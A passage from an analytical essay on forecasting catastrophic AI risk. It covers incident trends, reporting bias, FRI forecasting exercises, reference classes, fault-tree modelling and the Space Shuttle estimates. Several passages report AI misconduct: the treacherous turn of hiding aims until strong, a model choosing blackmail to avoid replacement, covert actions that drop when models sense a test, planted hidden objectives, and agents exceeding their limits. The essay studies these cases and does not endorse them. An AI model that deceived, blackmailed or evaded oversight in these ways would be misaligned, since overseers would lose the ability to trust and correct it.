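| A precursor occurs | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% | 9.9% |

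The forecaster sees the same evidence in both cases where harms fall. Her estimates differ because in each case she holds a different view of premise 4, that minor and major failures share causes. Near misses in American mines helped predict deaths, but injury rates at BP's refineries did little to predict explosions. She has to decide whether AI is more like the mines or the refineries before she can learn anything from the trend.

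The precursor raises the estimate by 21 percentage points, while the most informative fall lowers it by 7. The two effects are closer in size when measured in odds, which the precursor multiplies by 4 and the fall divides by 3.5. They differ more in percentage points because an estimate that is already low has little room to drop.

### Reporting changes and shared causes

A forecaster never sees harms directly. She sees a count, which can fall because people stopped reporting. Let w be the chance that reporting dropped enough to lower the count whatever really happened, and L the chance of a real fall. The chance of a falling count is then

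w + (1 − w) × L

Applied to the case with shared causes, where L is 20 per cent if risk is high and 70 per cent if it is low, this gives:

| Chance that reporting alone would lower the count (w) | Probability that risk is high, after the count falls |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that journalists have lost interest in cloned voices and fake videos, most of the reassurance from a falling count disappears. A falling count can even be bad news. Suppose companies would hide enough incidents to lower the count with 80 per cent probability in a dangerous world but 10 per cent in a safe one. The chance of a falling count is then 84 per cent in the dangerous world and 73 per cent in the safe one, so the forecaster should raise her estimate to 11.3 per cent.

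Multiplying the evidence from several related incidents can overstate the risk. Take three precursors, each four times as probable if risk is high. Multiplying the ratios gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and an estimate of 88 per cent, which is correct only if the incidents are independent given the level of risk. If one cause produced all three, and would have produced them together whether risk was high or low, the second and third add no evidence and the estimate stays at 31 per cent. If each later incident is 1.2 times as probable under high risk, given the ones before it, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 5.76 and the estimate is 39 per cent.

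The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute probably belong nearer the lower figures, because seemingly impossible tasks may have contributed to all three. Treating them as independent warnings would count that cause several times.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines AI systems gradually taking over the driving of trains, cars and military vehicles. They mostly work, but occasionally a driverless truck swerves into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement. Developers build smarter ones, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Those who keep warning of disaster have a long record of false alarms. When a team builds a system approaching superintelligence, it tests the system in an isolated environment, sees it behave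 well, and releases it.

The inference fails at that point because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. The early fall in accidents requires no deception, because it happens as the systems become more competent, and a competent system can have any aims.

A system that behaves well until it has power leaves the same record as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, 8 per cent likely to have visible bad aims, and 2 per cent likely to have hidden bad aims. Safe systems and those with hidden bad aims pass a test 95 per cent of the time, while those with visible bad aims pass 5 per cent of the time.

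| | Before testing | After one pass | After ten passes | After one failure instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 36.9% |
| Bad aims that show | 8% | 0.5% | almost 0% | 62.3% |
| Bad aims that it hides | 2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

One passed test cuts the total danger from 10 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and further passes never bring it below about 2.2 per cent. A failed test raises the total danger to 63 per cent but makes hidden aims less likely, since a system good at hiding its aims would have passed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, so they look more like the kind that tests can detect.

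One weakness in Bostrom's argument is that concealment is a skill. If AI systems acquire it gradually, some should try to deceive people before they are good at it, and developers should catch them. Years without a bungled attempt would then be evidence against hidden aims, but only if developers had been watching closely. The evidence would also apply only to systems too weak to hide their aims well, so it will stop being useful as systems improve. Christiano makes a version of this point about gradual learning when he doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long.

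### Evidence that a hiding system does not control

To tell a safe system from one that is hiding unsafe aims, a forecaster needs evidence that the system cannot control. This could come from tests that the system cannot distinguish from real use, methods that read its internal workings, or trials of a detection method on a system in which experimenters have planted a hidden aim.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was in a test. The model reached these conclusions on its own, so the two sets of runs may also differ in other ways.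 Still, a developer who saw only the runs in which the model said it was in a test would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the other set by a factor of more than eight.

Improvements from safety training can be equally ambiguous. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also found that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested, and they could not rule out that this explains part of the fall.

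In Anthropic's 2026 reruns of its break-ins, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model seems less likely to misbehave when it believes someone is testing for misbehaviour, and more likely to when it believes nothing real is at stake. A forecaster therefore has to know what the model believed before she can interpret its record.

Planting a hidden aim in a model gives a cleaner measurement. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. If an audit catches a hidden aim three times in four and never accuses a safe system, a clean audit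 has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. That result would lower the 2.2 per cent in the table to about 0.6 per cent, which no number of ordinary passes could do.

Four teams are too few to establish a detection rate, and the experimenters knew what they had planted. An aim that arose by itself in a more capable system might be harder to find. But researchers can improve this evidence by planting more aims, making them harder to find, and counting how many the auditors miss.

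### Is the belief immune to evidence?

Critics of AI pessimism say that its central premise, "AI is different", lets pessimists dismiss any contrary evidence. When someone cites a reassuring base rate, the pessimist replies that a sufficiently capable system will differ in whatever way matters. This reply is always available because nobody has specified the system. In the critics' view, pessimists also dismiss practical obstacles by assuming that enough intelligence would overcome them. Critics add that scholars with full archives still argue over how much the internet contributed to economic growth, so confident deductions about a technology that does not exist yet deserve even less trust.

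Bayes' rule makes part of this complaint precise. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates a forecaster might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If seeing a piece of evidence would lower the estimated probability that risk is high, failing to see it must raise that probability.

| Forecaster's view | If ordinary harms fall | If they do not |
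|---|---|---|
| The trend is irrelevant | 10% | 10% |
| Causes are mostly separate | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Causes are shared | 3.1% | 22.9% |

A pessimist who would have ignored a fall in AI incidents cannot cite the 55 per cent rise between 2024 and 2025 as support. An optimist who would have lowered his estimate to 3 per cent after a fall has to explain why he does not raise it to 23 per cent after this rise. He may reasonably answer that the count rose because use and press coverage grew, but he must then be equally sceptical of the next fall.

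Precursors can be informative even to someone who ignores the trend, and the same rule applies to them. With the earlier chances of 40 and 10 per cent, a precursor raises the estimate to 31 per cent and a period without one lowers it to 6.9 per cent. If the chances were 4 and 1 per cent, a precursor would still raise the estimate to 31 per cent, but its absence would lower it only to 9.7 per cent. A rare warning can therefore justify a large change in the estimate when quiet years justify only a small one, though critics may see this asymmetry as bad faith.

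Pessimists who give little weight to incident trends can still change their estimate in response to other evidence, just as a doctor who considers feeling well weak evidence of normal blood pressure will still believe the reading on the cuff. Their reply to critics that "AI is different" is fair only if they name evidence that would change their estimate. Better audits might count, as might capable systems behaving well in tests they demonstrably could not recognise as tests. Optimists could name evidence that would change theirs, such as an AI concealing an unauthorised action from its developers during ordinary use.

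Both sides should commit themselves before the evidence arrives and agree on what kind of claim they dispute. The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Incident counts bear directly on the factual premises and, if we know which failures share causes, on some of the causal ones. They cannot settle what counts as a catastrophe or how much risk is acceptable.

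### What forecasters say would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict distant events, has asked forecasters to make this kind of commitment. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exercise in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 25 per cent among the concerned participants and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics.

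Participants then estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and what they would think of the long-term risk if each one did. The researchers calculated what the risk estimates would be if the events did not happen. Most forecasts took about ten minutes, but four questions took about an hour each.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
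|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 32% / 22% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% / 23% | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
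| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI plays a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

These medians imply only rough likelihood ratios, because the numbers in a row may come from different people. A disaster with 10,000 deaths multiplies the concerned group's odds by about 1.4 and the sceptics' by 2.5. The evaluators' finding leaves the concerned group's odds unchanged but multiplies the sceptics' by about ten. The sceptics therefore respond more to bad news in relative terms, but they move less in percentage points because they start so low. By the averaging rule, a sceptic at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

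With ten minutes to think, the median participant in the concerned group said that escalating disasters would raise the risk to 37 per cent. With an hour, the median was 17 per cent, lower than the estimate if the disasters did not happen. The group had only 11 people, so its median could easily jump, and the one-hour version of the question included extra clarifications. But the lower answer may also be sensible, because a world that is still functioning after two AI disasters may have become more careful. Some concerned participants made a similar argument about the evaluators' finding: if testers are good enough to expose dangerous abilities by 2030, people are handling the problem better than expected. A warning can therefore lower the risk estimate if it shows that people are responding well, even though it is also evidence of danger.

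Of the questions on the list, the one about cyberattacks is the closest to a trend in ordinary harms. Its answer would not change the median concerned participant's estimate at all and would barely change the median sceptic's.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured each question's value of information, which is how far, on average, a forecaster expects the answer to shift her estimate, on a logarithmic scale that gives weight to small probabilities. They express it as a percentage of what she would learn if she were told whether the catastrophe will happen. For the question about 10,000 deaths, the median was 0.41 per cent among concerned forecasters and 0.01 per cent among sceptics.

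For comparison, in the illustrative cases the same formula makes learning whether harms fall worth about 0.6 per cent of complete knowledge if causes are mostly separate and 15 per cent if they are shared. The precursor is worth about 8 per cent. The comparison favours the illustrative cases, because they concern the level of risk, while the FRI's question concerns the catastrophe itself. Even so, both groups treated a major AI disaster as a weak signal, closer to the case with separate causes than to the one with shared causes.

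This is partly because rare events carry little expected information, however alarming they would be. The researchers call such events red flags. The sceptics' estimate would rise thirteenfold after two escalating disasters, but they gave those disasters only a 0.25 per cent chance of happening.

One event on the list, the disabling of an AI that had sought power, may already have happened. The question counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking and required that the system had cost at least $10 million to develop. OpenAI's shutdown of its agents in July 2026 arguably qualifies, although stopping a system's workloads is not quite the same as disabling it. If it does, the 2023 answers imply that the median concerned participant's estimate should now be about 30 per cent and the median sceptic's 0.2 per cent. Both estimates would have moved in the same direction but would still differ by a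 factor of 150.

No question came close to resolving the dispute. The question about evaluators would bring the groups closest together, but it would shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that change comes from the concerned participant becoming slightly less worried if evaluators find nothing. The researchers did not ask what people would think if several events happened together, so the study cannot show whether forecasters avoid counting a shared cause twice.

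The two groups began with different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the many species, such as large mammals, that died out after humans arrived. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so the FRI's method of asking a list of conditional questions can miss the difference. One remedy it offers is to borrow an opponent's model and fill in one's own probabilities.

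Participants actually changed their minds only slightly during the exercise. The sceptics' median rose to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public reacted to the release of GPT-4. That is evidence about the response to danger, and the accident record had not changed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) explores the limits of such exercises, in which opponents try to agree on tests of their views.

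The FRI's other study searched more widely for informative events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then said how each would affect their estimate that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. These were the most informative questions, next to the best of the popular ones from public forecasting sites:

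| Question | Share of complete knowledge |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI | 1.68% |
| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular questions (success in aligning superintelligence) | 0.28% |

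The most informative question combines a disaster with a failure to deal with it. This fits the argument that ordinary harms are reassuring only if people can repair their causes. It also suggests that a forecaster should track how companies and governments respond to incidents as closely as the incidents themselves. The experts gave more weight to capabilities and alignment, while the skilled forecasters gave more to concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues caution that only eight people made these estimates, often very quickly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) let the public forecast four of the most informative indicators, paired with the question about 2100.

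There is now some evidence on how well such forecasters predict AI. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the FRI's 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that AI then achieved. Both they and the AI experts had underestimated progress. As a judge of near-term progress, a forecaster who had given those results 50 per cent would be favoured over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 5. That would not settle whether the forecaster is also a better judge of catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues leave open even for 2030, when most of their own questions will have answers.

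## Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should move her estimate of catastrophic risk, but she needs a starting estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, the concerned group's starting estimate was 250 times the sceptics', and eight weeks of argument hardly narrowed the gap. If neither the aviation record nor the software record fits AI, she can take a base rate from another reference class, split the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, or use her judgement.

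### Other reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff made starting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. He looked for classes that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and for each class his estimate was how often its members had caused extinction or comparable harm.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
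|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | Human extinctions, of which there are none | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

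His estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, depending on how he combined the classes. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of humanity's resources.

Some of the spread comes from arithmetic choices. For new species, the ordinary average is 6.7 per cent, but the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.52 per cent. If one estimate is 10 per cent and another is 0.001 per cent, their ordinary average is 5 per cent and their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent, and forecasters have no agreed reason to prefer either. The result also depends on the unit counted, as it did for the years without an AI catastrophe. For inventions, Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. For the same history, this formula gives his lowest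 figure with 81 separate inventions and his highest with about seven broad categories of invention.

He calls the exercise rough, and the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. For existing AI systems, he gives a geometric mean of 0.139 per cent, which is higher than any value in the class. That is impossible for a correctly weighted mean.

The choice of reference class can matter as much as the arithmetic. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reports that about 34 per cent of all mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the normal rate would have removed about 4 per cent. He follows a review that attributes the losses mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. Nearly all large mammals died out, while the loss across all species in the past 500 years is a few per cent. A forecaster estimating what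 happens to a species when a more intelligent one arrives could therefore answer "a few per cent" or "nearly certain extinction", depending on whether she compares humans with all species or with large mammals. Large mammals in Africa fared best, probably because they had evolved alongside humans, whereas humans have not evolved alongside AI.

Steinhardt's other class consists of events that killed a large share of humanity. He collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists and divided each event's deaths by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1 per cent of people within a decade, which works out to about a 2 per cent chance of such an event each year. Events that killed 10 per cent were about a tenth as common, at 0.2 per cent a year, which implies a 5 per cent chance of one in the next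 25 years.

In these figures, an event twice as deadly is half as common. If we extend this pattern to an event that kills everyone, the rate is 0.02 per cent a year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. At that rate, we would expect about sixty extinctions in the around 300,000 years that humans have existed. The pattern must therefore fail somewhere above 10 per cent mortality, but the record contains too few events to show where. Below 1 per cent, Steinhardt found fewer events than the pattern predicts, perhaps because nobody recorded the smaller ones.

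None of the 11 events was an accident with a new technology. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology cannot by itself put AI far above the base rate, so he considers whether AI shares properties with things that have killed on this scale. Epidemics spread because germs copy themselves and adapt, and wars kill because large groups of people coordinate. AI can copy itself, and developers could probably train it to coordinate. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent he takes from the historical record. Two-thirds of his total is thus a personal judgement about how much those resemblances matter.

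### Reference class tennis

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, shows how easily base rates can lead two people to opposite answers. One points out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since people took up farming has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0 per cent. The other points out that each of about a dozen human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent successor that wiped it out, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis", and optimists who cite aviation and pessimists who cite software are doing the same thing.

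Alexander's successor species are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a changing climate may explain many of those extinctions. If we accept both records anyway, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/102 (about 1 per cent) for inventions and 13/14 (about 93 per cent) for successor species. A forecaster who thinks AI might belong to either class can weight the two probabilities by how well she thinks each class fits.

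| Weight on successor species | Weight on inventions | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |

Even a small weight on the alarming reference class accounts for most of the estimate. An optimist who wants to stay near 1 per cent has to be almost sure that AI does not belong with successor species, and a hundred harmless inventions cannot establish that. A pessimist has to defend a large weight, and the fate of earlier species does not show that AI is comparable to a species.

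Freitas-Groff finds the objection of "reference class tennis" informative but not fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing many of them helps locate a disagreement by showing which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his table, most of the reason for alarm comes from the effect of humans on other animals. But to settle how much weight each class deserves, the two sides have to argue about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the base rate then contributes little to the estimate.

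### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Engineers who build new machines have the same difficulty, and they usually respond by modelling how the machine could fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Analysts first write down the steps from a hazard to the final harm, then estimate the probability and damage at each step. They can draw an event tree, which starts from an initial event and branches each time a safeguard may work or fail, or a fault tree, which works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

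Consider the path to losing control of an AI system. Suppose agents exceed their limits ten times a year. One time in ten they reach an outside system, one time in ten nobody stops them soon enough, and one time in 1,000 they then gain enough control to damage a whole society. The yearly rate of catastrophe is

10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

Companies' incident records could supply the first three numbers. Nobody has data for the last, and if it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the rate would be 1 in 100 a year. The model can still show which number matters most and which safeguard would reduce the total, but it does not make the total reliable.

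Where data are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to state probabilities and then collecting their anonymous answers over several rounds. In one exercise they describe, researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest tasks that a language model could solve and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Analysts can revise the estimated probability when models improve. The experts' answers are still judgements, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people trust a number more when it looks precise.

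The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose 99 systems in every 100 are ordinary and get past each of three safeguards 10 per cent of the time, while one in 100 hides its aims and gets past each of them 90 per cent of the time. Tests of a single safeguard would show an average failure rate of 10.8 per cent. Multiplying three such rates gives 0.13 per cent, but the true chance that a system gets past all three is 0.83 per cent, more than six times as high. Most of that risk comes from the rare system that hides its aims. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on the others, but an analyst can include only the links she already suspects.

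Nuclear regulators use both pass-or-fail tests and probability estimates. An operator must show that if a main cooling pipe breaks and the worst single additional failure happens at the same time, the emergency system will protect the reactor core. This test doesn't require an estimate of how likely the break is. Analysts also model thousands of accident sequences to estimate how often the core would be damaged, how often radiation would escape, and how it would affect people nearby. Aviation also uses both methods. A manufacturer must prove that an aircraft can climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, while international guidance rates other hazards by likelihood and severity. The US Navy's submarine safety programme is stricter, and does not certify submarines on the basis of probabilities because nobody can verify them.

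Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine both approaches, but at present a developer could attempt only the probabilistic one. An aircraft maker can calculate from physics how much thrust one engine provides, but nobody can calculate from an AI model's design what it will refuse to do, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a specification.

Probabilistic models also omit whatever the analysts did not think of. The 1975 American reactor study predicted core melts several times less often than they have occurred. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, trace the gap to causes outside the model. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked the instruments to diagnose what was happening, and at Chernobyl the operators made a type of error that the analysts had left out. Of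 the three accidents they count, only Fukushima came from a risk that the study had covered. That one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000. This suggests that the analysts estimated the dangers they knew about fairly well, although a single accident is weak evidence.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think unimagined events are the main obstacle to estimating AI risk, since nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. They propose that one team should keep writing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one exercise they had to price a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction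 specified. Writing more scenarios would leave fewer events unimagined, and underwriters might find some frightening ones less plausible once they saw every step. But underwriters know from long experience what contamination and damaged buildings cost, and they have no experience of AI takeovers. Carpenter and colleagues model the process mathematically but do not estimate AI risk, and they accept that it cannot remove the ambiguity.

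### The Space Shuttle estimates

Forecasters can check few predictions of rare disasters, but they can check those for the Space Shuttle. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone on board, Challenger's in 1986 (the 25th flight) and Columbia's in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

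Even NASA officials gave inconsistent estimates. The agency's director of Shuttle operations later said that its estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A study for NASA just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. If we assume the risk was the same on every flight, we can calculate how likely the flight record that followed was under each figure.

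| Who made the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, as Feynman reported | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA before Challenger, according to its director of operations | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 52% |

The engineers' estimate looks nearly right against the overall record of two losses in 135 flights, or one in 67.5, but it was probably far too optimistic for the early flights, when the risk was higher. NASA later estimated the risk of each launch using a model that incorporated thirty years of flights, including both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues give the reconstructed risk of the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives it as 1 in 9 for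 each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

The reconstruction is also a model, and hindsight may have made it too pessimistic. If the newspaper's figures are right, the first 24 flights had only a 7 per cent chance of all returning safely. But those safe flights were weak evidence against the reconstruction, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8.5 per flight.

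NASA's managers had interpreted the early flights very differently. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, which the designers had not intended. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor left if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, because the crack shows that the designers have not understood the load. Officials also argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply, since the chance of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

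That rejected record would have given them a better estimate than their model did. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. The Shuttle had two boosters, so if each had failed at that rate, the chance of losing one would have been about 1 in 12. NASA's later reconstruction gave the same figure for the first flight, though the match is partly luck because the reconstruction covers the whole vehicle. Feynman thought mature rockets failed only about 1 time in 50, but even at that rate the boosters alone would have made the risk about 1 in 25.

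The Shuttle's main engines had been tested for about 250,000 seconds in total, far more than the complete vehicle, but estimates of their failure rate still differed widely. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and NASA management 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman based his estimate on the test record, which showed a learning curve, with 13 of the 16 serious failures in the first half of the testing. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is at least 1 failure in 500 missions for each engine, not counting known problems that the engineers had not solved.

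The risk for the Shuttle as a whole fell unevenly rather than along a smooth learning curve. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the two accidents, which killed both crews and showed engineers what to fix. It also rose at times. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the vehicle and the risk of losing it went up by about 80 per cent. By the end of the programme, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start.

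Benjamin and colleagues use the same reconstruction to measure how much risk a careful analysis would have missed. Before the 25th flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed model could have predicted at the time. The factor was about ten for early rockets in the Soviet Soyuz family and about three for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket needed almost no correction because its designers had started with an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing. An analyst could therefore multiply a model's risk estimate by a factor that depends on how new the design is. For AI, she would have to choose that factor without past disasters to check it against, and a factor of ten might be far too small for a system that can work around its safeguards.

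### When the argument itself may be wrong

The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was the risk on the assumption that their reasoning was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) examined this kind of assumption in *Probing the Improbable*, where their main example was the argument that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, could not destroy the Earth. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, then

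P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

When the first term is tiny, the second can exceed it many times over. Suppose someone in 1985 had been 99 per cent sure of the managers' argument, and thought that if it was wrong the Shuttle would fail as often as other rockets, about 1 time in 25. Her estimate should have been

(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.04) ≈ 0.00041

or about 1 in 2,400, some forty times the managers' figure, even though she thought they were almost certainly right.

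The same calculation applies to an argument that an AI system is safe, such as a claim by its developers that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 920,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 |

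How much a possible mistake in the argument matters depends on how dangerous the system would seem without it. If there was little reason to worry in the first place, the possibility of a mistake hardly matters. For example, a possible error in a manufacturer's calculations would lead few people to raise their estimate of the chance that a new toaster will end civilisation. To use the formula, a forecaster still needs to estimate the risk if the argument fails, which again requires reference classes and judgement.

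Capable people do make such mistakes. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because one form of lithium in the fuel reacted when they had assumed it would not. Checking the same calculation again would not have caught the error. In the fourth row of the table, adding a second argument that could fail only for unrelated reasons would make the chance that both are wrong 1 in 10,000 and cut the overall risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 91,000.

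The chance of model error also weakens confident pessimism. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it contains a mistake, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it did, the overall estimate is about 71 per cent. A long argument about how superhuman AI would behave could be wrong at many steps, so confidence in its conclusion should not exceed confidence in the argument.

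A forecaster might have begun 99 per cent sure of the Shuttle managers' argument, with a 1 in 25 chance of loss per flight as the only alternative. After a loss within 25 flights, that forecaster should have put the chance that the managers were wrong at about 96 per cent. An irrecoverable AI failure would refute a mistaken safety argument just as decisively, but nobody could use the lesson.

### Whether governments should use such estimates

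Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these methods can justify government policy. To persuade a sceptic by induction, a forecaster needs a reference class, and they think human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to have one. Deduction needs a theory like the one astronomers have for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from physics how often larger ones should occur and how much dust they would raise. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has equations for either.

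That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. In the FRI's 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the graph.

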